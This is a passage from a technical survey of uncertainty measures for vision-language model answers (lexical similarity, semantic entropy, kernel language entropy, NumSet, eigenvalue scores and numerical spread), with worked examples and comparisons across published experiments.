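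Such pairs can make the average very misleading. Suppose a model is guessing which side an object is on, and in ten samples it answers "it is on the left" five times and "it is on the right" five times. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are identical and 25 score 0.80, so the lexical similarity is 0.89. The five answers about the bag, four of which more or less agree, score only 0.55. A system that withheld answers scoring below 0.7 would withhold the answer about the red bag but show the user the left-or-right guess.

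Lexical similarity can also be low among answers that agree, because wording varies, which causes the same problem for predictive entropy. Agnimo and colleagues note that lexical similarity can't distinguish a paraphrase from a real disagreement. Fomicheva and colleagues saw some use in this sensitivity to wording for translation, since a sentence with many possible translations may be ambiguous or hard. But for a question about what someone is holding, the number of ways to phrase the answer is weak evidence of whether it is right.

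### Answer length, stock phrases and single words

The coin flip scores so high because both answers contain the words "it is on the". VLMs often produce shared wording like this by repeating part of the question. If we put "the woman is holding" in front of each of the five answers about the bag, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.83, although the answers disagree as much as before. A prompt that asks for complete sentences can therefore make a model look more certain.

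Two of the repeated runs for the mistranslated Estonian sentence also share a frame. They have nine of their eleven words in common and score 0.82 by ROUGE-L, although one is about a thread and a penny and the other about a bullet and a candle. Averaging over more runs helps here because the other runs don't keep the same frame. The four runs that Fomicheva and colleagues print average 0.36, compared with 0.93 for the four runs of the well-translated sentence.

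Longer answers tend to score lower when they don't share a frame. Asked to describe the photograph, a model might write "a woman in a dark coat waits at a crossing" in one sample and "someone stands by the road holding a red bag" in another. Both can be true, but they share only the word "a", so their ROUGE-L score is 0.11. Samples of unequal length also score lower. *Generating with Confidence* gives the example of asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. A model might answer "Olympia" or "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece". The two answers agree but score 0.22, because seven of the eight words in the longer one have no match.

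Lexical similarity has the same length bias as marking rules based on word overlap. If such a rule marks the answers, lexical similarity can seem to detect errors while mainly detecting long answers. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in their VLM benchmark, where scores that seemed to detect unclear images or questions may have depended on answer length.

With one-word answers, ROUGE-L and Jaccard similarity both reduce to exact matching, so each pair scores 1 or 0 and the average is the share of pairs that match. If a model answers "yes" eight times and "no" twice, 28 pairs of "yes" and one pair of "no" match, which gives 29/45, or 0.64. For questions with two possible answers, the average ranks questions exactly as majority agreement does. With more options, it carries slightly more information because it also depends on how the minority answers split. If six of ten answers match,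 the average is 0.47 when the other four are identical and 0.33 when they all differ.

Seifi and colleagues found that VLMs often repeat the same short answer word for word, even at temperature 1. Every question where this happens has a lexical similarity of exactly 1, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong, so many questions are tied.

### When lexical similarity is a strong baseline

Despite these failures, the measure has practical advantages. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list scores based on Jaccard similarity as needing neither token probabilities nor an additional model, while semantic entropy in its original form needs both. A second model has to be run and maintained, and it makes mistakes, particularly on specialised vocabulary or in languages that were rare in its training data. Anyone can also check a surprising word-overlap score by hand.

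Comparing the answers takes almost no computation. To find the longest common subsequence of two 20-word answers, a program fills in a grid of 400 cells, so comparing all 45 pairs among ten samples takes 18,000 simple steps. Generating the samples still takes as much computation as in any other sampling method, which limits the saving. Kuhn and colleagues point out that their second model, which judges whether two answers mean the same, also takes little computation compared with generating the answers.

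Lexical similarity also avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether "a red handbag" counts as "a red bag", because it gives the pair a word-overlap score of 0.67. *Generating with Confidence* argues that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree, since "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Shi and colleagues likewise criticise scores that depend mostly on the number of groups, because they ignore how close the groups are. But word overlap measures closeness in wording, and it gives "Olympia" and "Greece" a similarity of zero. Its graded scores are informative only where answers that are closer in meaning also share more words.

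This is most likely when answers are phrases of similar length that vary only in the words that matter, as in "a red bag" and "a blue umbrella". In the text-only tests in *Generating with Confidence*, where answers were mostly of this kind, lexical similarity beat the number of distinct meanings in all twelve combinations of model and dataset as a way to decide which answers to reject. It matched or beat semantic entropy in four of the nine combinations that allowed a comparison. Shi and colleagues tested 13 VLMs. Lexical similarity had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy for six of them on open-ended questions about everyday images, but for none on questions about medical scans.

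## Semantic entropy: how spread out the meanings are

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings. Its formula is the same as for predictive entropy, but the probabilities of answers with the same meaning are added together first. Kuhn and two colleagues introduced it for text-only models in 2023. A year later, the three of them and Jannik Kossen published a revised version in *Nature*.

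P(meaning | image, question) = sum of P(answer | image, question) over all answers with that meaning

semantic entropy = − Σ P(meaning | image, question) × ln P(meaning | image, question)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats whether we compute it over answers or meanings. If the model answers "It's Paris" instead of "Rome" with probability 0.4, the predictive entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

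Pooling also corrects predictive entropy's incorrect ranking. The ten ways of saying that the woman is holding a red bag now score 0 instead of 2.30, while the guess between "left" and "right" stays at 0.69. The exact semantic entropy never exceeds the exact predictive entropy, and the difference between them is the entropy due to wording.

### How the grouping works

The method treats two answers as having the same meaning, and puts them in the same semantic set, if each entails the other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A second language model, the judge, tests for entailment.

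The first sampled answer starts the first set. The software then compares each new answer with the first member of every existing set. If the judge finds that the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that set. If no set matches, the new answer starts another set.

For the photograph of the woman, the two "a red bag" answers and "red bag" go in the first set. "A red handbag" entails "a red bag", because every handbag is a bag, but "a red bag" doesn't entail "a red handbag", so a strict judge puts the handbag in a second set. "A wallet" matches neither and goes in a third. A more lenient judge would put the handbag with the bags, leaving two sets.

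Comparing only with the first member can save work. In this example, a strict judge makes ten judgements instead of the twenty needed to test every pair in both directions. If ten samples all differ, this saves nothing, and the judge has to run 90 times.

The shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so an answer that matches one member of a set matches them all. Kuhn and colleagues concede that a real judge breaks this rule, so the sets can depend on the order of the samples. Suppose a judge equates "purse" with "handbag" and "handbag" with "bag", but not "purse" with "bag". If "handbag" comes first, the other two join it and the entropy is 0. If the order is "purse", "bag", "handbag", then "handbag" joins "purse" and "bag" stays alone, which gives 0.64 nats when each answer counts equally. Kuhn and colleagues checked their own sets and found no noticeable problem of this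 kind.

### Three estimates from the same sets

Like predictive entropy, semantic entropy can't be computed exactly because most possible answers are never sampled. Researchers estimate it in three different ways and call all three estimates "semantic entropy".

The oldest is a sampling average. It takes the estimate for predictive entropy and replaces each answer's probability with that of its set:

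sampling average = −(1/N) × [ln P(set of sample 1) + ln P(set of sample 2) + … + ln P(set of sample N)]

The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its sampled wordings. If a handbag counts as a bag, four of the five samples belong to a set with probability 0.55 and the wallet belongs to one with probability 0.05, so the average negative log probability is 1.08 nats. This equals the part that came from meaning when we split the predictive entropy in two. If the handbag has its own set, the average is 1.54 nats.

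Kuhn and colleagues used this estimate, although their printed formula averages over sets instead of samples. That formula gives a set with one sample as much weight as a set with nine, so for the second Paris example it would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33.

A weakness of the sampling average is that a set's probability leaves out every wording that was not sampled. If all five samples had been "a red bag", the estimate would be 1.20 nats, even though they share one meaning.

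Farquhar and colleagues switched to normalised set probabilities. They divide each set's probability by the total for all sampled sets, so that the results sum to one, and then use the normalised values in the entropy formula. If two sets have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05, the normalised values are 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 and 0.05/0.60 = 0.08, and the entropy is 0.29 nats. If there is only one set, the entropy is always 0.

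Farquhar and colleagues also length-normalise each answer's probability first, as do Seifi and colleagues for VLMs. Hoche and colleagues write the estimate with plain answer probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues call the method Rao–Blackwellized, after a statistical technique for making estimates less noisy, but *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) puts "so-called" before the name.

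Normalising assumes that the 0.40 of probability belonging to unsampled answers is divided among the meanings in the same proportions as the probability of the sampled answers. That may be far from the truth. For example, the 0.40 could consist of eight answers at 0.05 each. The exact semantic entropy would then be 0.20 nats if all eight were further wordings of the red bag, and 1.68 nats if each had a different meaning.

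The third estimate, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each set instead of token probabilities. Three sets with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 give 0.95 nats, and two sets with 4/5 and 1/5 give 0.50. Farquhar and colleagues found that this text-only version performed about as well as the normalised one on models where they could compute both. But it is coarse, because ten samples allow at most 42 different values, one for each possible combination of set sizes, and the smallest value above 0 is 0.33.

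### Whether repeated answers count twice

Estimates based on probabilities also depend on how repeated answers are counted. "A red bag" came up twice, so the software can add its probability of 0.30 to the set once or twice. The definition sums over different wordings, so the probability should be added once. But LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of a library that computes many uncertainty scores, by default adds it each time the answer appears. Hoche and colleagues likewise write their normalisation as a sum over all samples.

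Counting repeats weights a probable answer twice, by its probability and by how often it appears. With many samples, each wording's weight becomes proportional to the square of its probability. For a model that answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, the normalised estimate approaches 0.22 nats, while the true entropy is 0.50 nats.

The "probability" of a set can exceed one in the sampling average. Ten samples of "yes" at 0.95 each add up to 9.5, so the default setting in LM-Polygraph returns −2.25, although an entropy can't be negative. Such a score may still rank questions well, since more certain answers score lower.

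The choices together produce this range of values for the photograph, in nats:

| Estimate | Three sets, each wording once | Three sets, repeats counted | Two sets, each wording once | Two sets, repeats counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling average | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Normalised | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Normalised, with length-normalised answers | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
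| Discrete | – | 0.95 | – | 0.50 |

LM-Polygraph also has a "direct" option, for which it cites *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024). That paper argues that semantic entropy was introduced without proper theoretical grounding, and derives estimators from the theory of classification. The library's version sums one term per sample, whereas the entropy formula sums one per set, so a set with three samples counts three times.

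### The *Nature* experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 400 questions from each of five datasets. They asked for full-sentence answers and withheld the background passages supplied with some questions, since the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised predictive entropy.

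The earlier gains on short answers were much smaller. On the trivia questions that Kuhn and colleagues used, which mostly have answers of a word or two, grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.828. We would expect this if grouping helps by removing differences in wording, because full sentences can be worded in more ways.

Two paragraphs rarely agree on every point, so Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims and scored each claim separately. For 21 biographies written by GPT-4, they had a model extract 150 claims and write six questions for each. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, the researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the claim's six questions. This average detected the 45 false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to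 be true.

These models are now old, but the procedure has changed little. If anything, the recommended number of samples has fallen. In a summary on their group's website, Farquhar and colleagues say that about five are plenty.

### Which model judges sameness

The discrete value for the photograph is 0.95 with three sets and 0.50 with two. An even split between left and right gives 0.69, so the decision about handbags determines which of the two answers a system would withhold first.

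Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets, and DeBERTa's labels matched theirs on 93 percent of the trivia answers and about 95 percent of the reading-task answers. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61 percent.

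Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments. A general language model can also follow instructions about what counts as the same meaning. Small entailment models need less compute, but Hoche and colleagues warn that slight changes in phrasing or an extra correct detail can change these models' judgments.

The judge also needs to be given the question. "Paris" on its own does not entail "the capital of France is Paris", because a single word is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer, and Farquhar and colleagues included it in their prompt. Seifi and colleagues gave their judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, only the two answers and a request to reply yes or no. If the question is whether the woman is holding a bag, a model might answer "yes" in one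 sample and "she is" in another, and a judge without the question has no good basis for grouping them.

On MM-Vet, a dataset of varied questions about images, Seifi and colleagues' ten short free-form samples fell into 5.6 sets on average, slightly more than the 5.2 for full-sentence answers on another dataset. The judge may have put some answers with the same meaning into separate sets. The researchers used only one judge for all their semantic scores, so its mistakes affect every score.

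False splits are common when one answer is more specific than another, as with the handbag, or with the year and the full date of the BSkyB launch. Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule for the short answers in their biography test, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This puts the handbag with the bags and the date with the year. However, contradictory answers can then end up in the same set because of a vague one. If the first sample is "a bag", both "a handbag" and "a backpack" can join its set, and the entropy is 0 even though the last two conflict.

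Better grouping of answers can improve semantic entropy considerably. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, argue that entailment alone is fragile when answers vary in length. They first merged identical answers, then answers whose embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) were very close. They used an entailment model only for the remaining pairs, then checked borderline cases. Across two text-only models and three question sets, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all six combinations, by 0.016 to 0.173. The largest gain was from 0.533, barely above chance, to 0.706. Semantic entropy can therefore perform poorly because the answers were grouped badly, even when the spread of meanings is informative.

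### A judge that does not see the image

With a VLM, unlike a text-only model, whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on an image. In the experiments by Seifi and colleagues, the judge compares the text of two answers without access to the image. Asked who is holding the umbrella, a model might answer "the woman on the left" in one sample and "the woman in the green coat" in another. Neither phrase entails the other, so a text-only judge counts them as different meanings, and the model looks uncertain even if both answers refer to the same woman.

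The reverse error hides disagreement. For a photograph with two men and two cars, two samples may both give the answer "the man next to the car". Because the wording is identical, the answers go into one set without any check, even if the rest of each sample makes clear that they describe different men.

Object names raise the same problem. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows an image for which the correct answer is "bag" and a model's answer, "pouch", counts as wrong. In another photograph, both words could be acceptable names for the same thing. Whether the two words belong in one set therefore depends on the image and the standard used for marking.

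A VLM could serve as the judge and look at the image, but every comparison would take more compute. If the judge were the model under test, it might also misread the image in the same way it did when answering.

### Giving partial credit for similar meanings

Even with a perfect judge, semantic entropy only records whether two answers fall in the same set, not how close their meanings are. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) criticize it for separating "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". For the woman in the photograph, it treats "handbag" as no closer to "bag" than "wallet" is.

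Kernel language entropy starts with a table of similarities between all pairs of samples, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. The eigenvalues of this table show how strongly the samples cluster. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they can replace probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics.

Hoche and colleagues prove that when every similarity is either 1 or 0, the unscaled table has one non-zero eigenvalue for each meaning, equal to the number of samples with that meaning. If the five answers about the photograph form three sets, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 1. Dividing by five gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95 nats, the same as the discrete semantic entropy. With two sets, it is 0.50. Similarities between 0 and 1 can represent answers that partly share a meaning. For example, if "a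 red handbag" has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the three bag answers, the eigenvalues are 3.32, 1 and 0.68, and the entropy is 0.86.

Nikitin and colleagues treat the samples as points in a network, with links weighted by the judge's verdicts. They apply a formula for how heat spreads along the links, so two samples can count as similar because both resemble a third. Seifi and colleagues weight each link by the number of directions in which entailment holds (0, 1 or 2). With their settings, the photograph scores 1.39 if the handbag has no link to the bags, 1.30 if entailment holds in one direction and 1.10 if it holds in both. Five identical answers score 0.68 instead of 0, so the score is useful for ranking questions but doesn't measure uncertainty in nats.

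Graded similarity helps most when the samples scatter over many sets. If ten samples form ten sets, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30, whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that this scattering becomes more likely as models give longer answers. On their text-only datasets, Llama 3.1 averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for an older Llama 2 model. The number of sets was strongly correlated with answer length.

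Their alternative, semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, does without sets:

score = −(1/N) × Σ over samples i of ln [ Σ over samples j of exp(similarity of i and j ÷ τ) ]

The inner sum adds up each sample's similarity to all samples, including itself. The exponential gives the most similar samples the most weight, especially when the scale factor τ is small, so one odd answer matters less than in a plain average. The similarity can be ROUGE-L, the output of an entailment model or the closeness of two embeddings. With ROUGE-L and τ = 1, the five answers about the bag score −2.29. Five identical answers would score −2.61, and five with no words in common would score −1.90.

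Nguyen and colleagues prove that discrete semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. If every pair within a set has the same, suitably chosen similarity and pairs from different sets add nothing, the inner sum for each sample equals the fraction of all samples that are in its set.

### When different wording looks like different meaning

Without the sets, differences in wording can again be counted as disagreement. Ta and colleagues point out that if all the answers mean the same thing but their wordings are some distance apart, the average pairwise distance is still above zero. They make this objection to both nearest-neighbour entropy and kernel language entropy.

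How much synonyms inflate the entropy depends on the similarity measure. If half the samples say "sofa" and half say "couch", ROUGE-L gives the two halves a similarity of 0, just as it would for "sofa" and "lamp". A judge that recognises the synonyms gives them full similarity, so kernel language entropy based on its verdicts treats them like repeats of one answer. The inflation harms a ranking of questions only because it differs between them, since some answers can be phrased in many more ways than others.

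Ta and colleagues propose grouping the answers before measuring distances. They choose the most central answer in each set as its representative, then average the distance between representatives, weighted by the shares of their sets. Differences in wording within a set no longer count. A false split also raises the score less than in semantic entropy, because representatives such as "a red bag" and "a red handbag" are close together.

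Their full method also alters the image between samples, but they tested the scoring rule separately on unaltered images from A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge. Its AUROC was only 0.009 to 0.015 higher than that of semantic entropy for three VLMs. The comparison with nearest-neighbour entropy is less clear, because the paper gives two different results for that score on the same dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL they are 0.700 and 0.744, and their rule, which groups first, scored 0.711, between the two.

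## Counting distinct meanings, and answers that are numbers

The number of semantic sets, or NumSet, is the number of distinct meanings among the sampled answers. It uses the same grouping as semantic entropy but ignores how many samples fall into each set. For the five answers about the woman in the photograph, NumSet is 3 if the handbag counts as a separate meaning and 2 if it belongs with the bags. Kuhn and colleagues tested NumSet in their experiments on semantic entropy. Lin, Trivedi and Sun later used it as a baseline in *Generating with Confidence* because it needs only the text of the answers.

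### What the count leaves out

Discrete semantic entropy can't exceed the logarithm of NumSet, and it reaches that limit only when all the sets are the same size. With two sets, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If ten samples split five to five, the entropy is 0.69, but if they split nine to one, it is 0.33. NumSet is 2 in both cases, even though the model gives one answer far more often than the other in the second.

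The two scores can also rank questions in opposite orders. Ten answers split eight, one and one across three meanings have a NumSet of 3 and an entropy of 0.64. This split is more uncertain than an even split between two meanings when measured by NumSet, but slightly less uncertain when measured by entropy.

Like majority agreement, NumSet has only ten possible values with ten samples, so ties are common and it is hard to choose a cut-off. A system that answers only when NumSet is 1 will withhold an answer that nine of the ten samples support. If it also answers when NumSet is 2, it will do so even when the samples are split evenly between two answers.

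The count can't exceed the number of samples either. Ten samples with ten meanings score 10, whether the model has ten possible answers or a thousand. Below that ceiling, the count still depends on the number of samples. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, both turn up in 41 percent of sets of five samples, 65 percent of sets of ten and 88 percent of sets of twenty. A cut-off tuned on five samples is therefore too strict for twenty. *Uncertainty-o* (2025), a method for models that handle images, video and other media, divides entropy by the maximum that the number of samples allows. This puts scores on a common scale but can't recover a meaning that no sample contained.

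*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* treats the missing meanings like the unseen species in an ecological survey. Under its simple model of how common each meaning is, ten samples should miss at least one whenever there are more than four. An old correction, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of meanings that appear exactly once:

estimated number of meanings = NumSet × N ÷ (N − meanings seen once)

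Here N is the number of samples. For the photograph, the formula gives 3 × 5 ÷ (5 − 2) = 5 meanings with three sets, and 2.5 with two. It divides by zero when every sample has its own meaning. It also effectively assumes that all meanings are equally likely, so its estimate is usually too low when some are rare.

Missed meanings also lower the estimated entropy. The same paper took semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and tried to estimate it from ten. On text-only biomedical questions, the mean squared error of discrete semantic entropy was between 1.64 and 2.04 for the five models tested. Correcting for unseen meanings reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83.

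### A count that need not be a whole number

Lin and colleagues proposed a continuous version of NumSet to handle answers that are neither the same nor entirely different. For each pair of answers, an entailment model estimates the probability that each one entails the other, and the average of the two probabilities is the pair's similarity. If the probability that "a red handbag" entails "a red bag" is 1 and the probability of the reverse is 0, their similarity is 0.5.

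The answers then form a network whose links have these similarities as weights. Each answer's degree, d, is the sum of its similarities to all the samples, including 1 for itself. Dividing the similarity of answers i and j by √(dᵢ × dⱼ) gives a normalised table. Subtracting this table from the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives the normalised Laplacian. The score comes from its eigenvalues, λ:

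eigenvalue score = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

If every similarity is 1 within a set and 0 between sets, the score equals NumSet. Each answer in a set of n has degree n, so the set becomes an n-by-n block in which every entry is 1/n. This block has one eigenvalue of 1 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 0. Subtracting the block from the identity changes these to one 0 and n − 1 ones. Only the zero eigenvalue contributes to the score, so each set adds 1. The answers about the photograph form three sets, so their eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 3.

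Giving the handbag a similarity of 0.5 to each of the three bag answers changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0, 0.74, 1 and 1, so the score is 2.26, between the two possible counts. When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the score can be checked by hand, because it equals the sum of 1/d over all the answers, where d is an answer's degree. The three bag answers have degree 3.5, the handbag 2.5 and the wallet 1, so the sum is 3/3.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/1 = 2.26.

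The eigenvalue score also doesn't depend on the order of the samples. With the inconsistent verdicts on "purse", "handbag" and "bag" described earlier, NumSet is 1 or 2 depending on which answer comes first, while the eigenvalue score is 1.5 in any order.

The eigenvalue score can be lower than the number of meanings already found in the samples, as 2.26 is lower than 3. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* treats this as a defect and takes the larger of the eigenvalue score and the Good–Turing estimate, which would give 5 for the photograph. But whether 2.26 is too low depends on whether the handbag really is a third answer.

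### How the counts performed on text

NumSet performed poorly in early tests. Lin and colleagues tested it on OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded, using three text-only question datasets and 20 samples per question. Its AUROC for predicting whether each sample was correct ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. The eigenvalue score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89, higher than NumSet's in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It also beat semantic entropy in six of the nine combinations that had both. Taking more samples improved NumSet's performance only slightly.

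Their grouping rule may have lowered NumSet's performance. The rule merges two answers if the entailment model assigns a higher probability to entailment than to contradiction in both directions, even when "neither" has the highest probability. Unrelated answers can therefore end up in the same set.

A similar problem affects eigenvalue scores that define similarity as the absence of contradiction. A model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its ten answers included "a large flock of birds", "because they were" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of the answers contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score was low, while the entailment-based score was high. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of formula, and that entailment worked best in their tests. Agnimo and colleagues tested three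 text-only models and instead recommend contradiction-based network scores as candidates for short factual answers when only the text is available.

Later comparisons of the eigenvalue score with semantic entropy also disagree. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* ranked the eigenvalue score higher for detecting errors, using five models of up to 12 billion parameters. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The eigenvalue score had a lower (worse) prediction rejection ratio than semantic entropy for two of them on question answering and for all three on translation.

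### Getting a number out of an answer

Many questions about images ask for a number, such as the number of cars in a car park, the pressure on a gauge or the height of a bar in a chart. The sampled answers can differ by a little or a lot, but software has to extract the numbers before it can compare them.

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about reading instruments. Its grading program searches the text after a marker such as "Answer:" and accepts integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. If it finds several numbers, it takes the last, which is correct for "15 minus 3 is 12" but turns "12 cars and 3 vans" into 3. Answers in words, such as "twelve" or "a dozen", need their own rules. One parsing mistake adds at most one set to NumSet, but it can greatly inflate a measure of numerical spread.

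Some samples contain no number at all. *UVLM* (2026), a tool for running VLMs repeatedly on the same image, drops these before taking a majority vote. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which measured how much text-only models' numerical answers vary, replaces them with zero. If four samples are "12" and the fifth is "the cars are too blurred to count", dropping the fifth leaves perfect agreement. Replacing it with zero gives a standard deviation of 4.8, which depends mostly on the size of the other answers. It is better to report the share of samples without a number as a separate warning.

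Units also cause false disagreements. "2.5 m" and "250 cm" are the same length, but a program that compares only the digits treats them as far apart. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, converts chart values using the units and scale notes in the table before it compares them. Clock times need extra care because they wrap around. On a dial, 11:55 and 00:05 are ten minutes apart, but after conversion to seconds they differ by 42,600.

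### How close counts as the same

Two people reading the same bar chart might reasonably say 247 and 250, so researchers usually allow a tolerance when they grade numerical answers. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ten chart benchmarks and models that allow an error of 5 percent. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) allows 2 percent because its human readers stayed within that margin. For distances in rooms, *ROOT* (2024) accepts estimates from half to twice the true value under its looser rule. MeasureBench gives each instrument its own interval, such as 64 ± 2 psi for one pressure gauge.

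These rules compare an answer with the truth, but grouping samples requires the same choice. *UVLM* lets users treat numbers within a set percentage of each other as equal. The result can depend on which number the percentage is taken of, because 95 is within 5 percent of 100 but 100 is not within 5 percent of 95. *ParseBench-2* avoids this asymmetry for charts with printed values by taking the percentage of whichever number is larger in magnitude.

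A percentage tolerance is also wrong for some numbers. *ChartQAPro* (2025) allows a 5 percent error for most numerical answers but requires years to match exactly, because 2008 and 2009 differ by only 0.05 percent. Bus routes and shirt numbers also need exact matching, since they are labels and 12 is no closer to 13 than to 40. Near zero, a percentage tolerance allows almost no error. For charts without printed values, *ParseBench-2* therefore allows an error of 1 percent of the value or 2 percent of the chart's data range, whichever is larger.

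### Twelve cars, thirteen or forty

Suppose a model answers "there are 12 cars" three times and "there are 13 cars" twice. The answers form two sets, with a discrete semantic entropy of 0.67. Answers with different numbers share three of their four words, so the average ROUGE-L across all pairs is 0.85. Replacing 13 with 40 in both answers changes none of these figures. Predictive entropy also stays the same if the model gives "40" the probability it gave "13".

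Measures of numerical spread do reflect the difference. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the samples, here the distance between the second and fourth sorted values. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median.

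| Score | 12, 12, 12, 13, 13 | 12, 12, 12, 40, 40 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| Majority agreement | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 13.72 | 1.41 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 28 | 2 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

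In the last column, every answer is within two of 13, yet NumSet and the entropy are both at their maximum for five samples. A system using either score would withhold this estimate before the one whose answers switch between 12 and 40. That is reasonable if the user needs the exact count, but not if they want to know roughly how full the car park is.

Grouping numbers within a tolerance helps somewhat. With a tolerance of 10 percent of the larger number, 12 and 13 merge into one set with an entropy of 0, while 12 and 40 stay separate. But tolerance isn't transitive, so the grouping can depend on which answer the software starts with. The five neighbouring counts form three sets if it starts with 11 and can form two if it starts with 12. The size of a gap beyond the tolerance still doesn't affect the score, so 12 and 14 score the same as 12 and 40.

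Each measure of spread has a weakness. The median absolute deviation is 0 whenever more than half the samples agree exactly, so it misses the two answers of 40. If nine of ten samples are 12 and one is 40, the interquartile range is also 0. The standard deviation is 8.4, whether the 40 is a real answer or a parsing error. The coefficient of variation makes large and small counts comparable, but it depends on where the scale's zero is. Readings of 1 °C and 3 °C give 0.50, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit give 0.05.

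### Tests of numerical spread on VLMs

Researchers have tested numerical spread on VLMs, but their main results do not compare it with NumSet or semantic entropy. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) had models convert the same chart into a table up to 20 times. They matched rows and columns across the tables, took the median of each cell as the answer, and divided the median absolute deviation by that median to get an uncertainty score. Charts with higher scores tended to have less accurate tables.

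The same experiments show why counting distinct answers works poorly for charts. Berkane and colleagues ran one specialised model 20 times on each of 1,000 charts without printed values. For 99.4 percent of the charts, at least one table differed from the others, so a count of distinct tables would flag nearly every chart.

Exact agreement and numerical spread can also rank models differently. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had fine-tuned VLMs mark the same exam answers five times. Pixtral repeated its mark exactly on 36.4 percent of the criteria and Qwen2.5-VL on 41.9 percent. Yet Pixtral's marks had the smaller average standard deviation, 0.295 against 0.322, so they varied on more criteria but by smaller amounts.

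In *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs about the width and slope of pavements in 514 photographs from Seoul, where surveyors had measured the true values. They used the spread of repeated answers to build intervals that should have contained the true value 90 percent of the time, but the intervals contained it only 17 to 47 percent of the time. For the images with the most consistent answers, the intervals missed the true value up to 96 percent of the time.

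The 96 percent is partly due to how narrow the intervals are. When answers are nearly identical, even a small error puts the true value outside the interval, so the figure doesn't prove that consistent answers were further from the truth than scattered ones. But it does rule out reading the spread as a margin of error. All four models overestimated the width, and a bias shared by every sample doesn't increase the spread.

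Lieu and colleagues corrected the intervals by checking how far they had to widen to contain 90 percent of the true values on images with known measurements. The corrected intervals reached that target, but the best model's intervals for width extended about a metre on either side on average. They are generally too imprecise to check compliance with accessibility rules, though they may help to screen pavements that are far from the legal limit.

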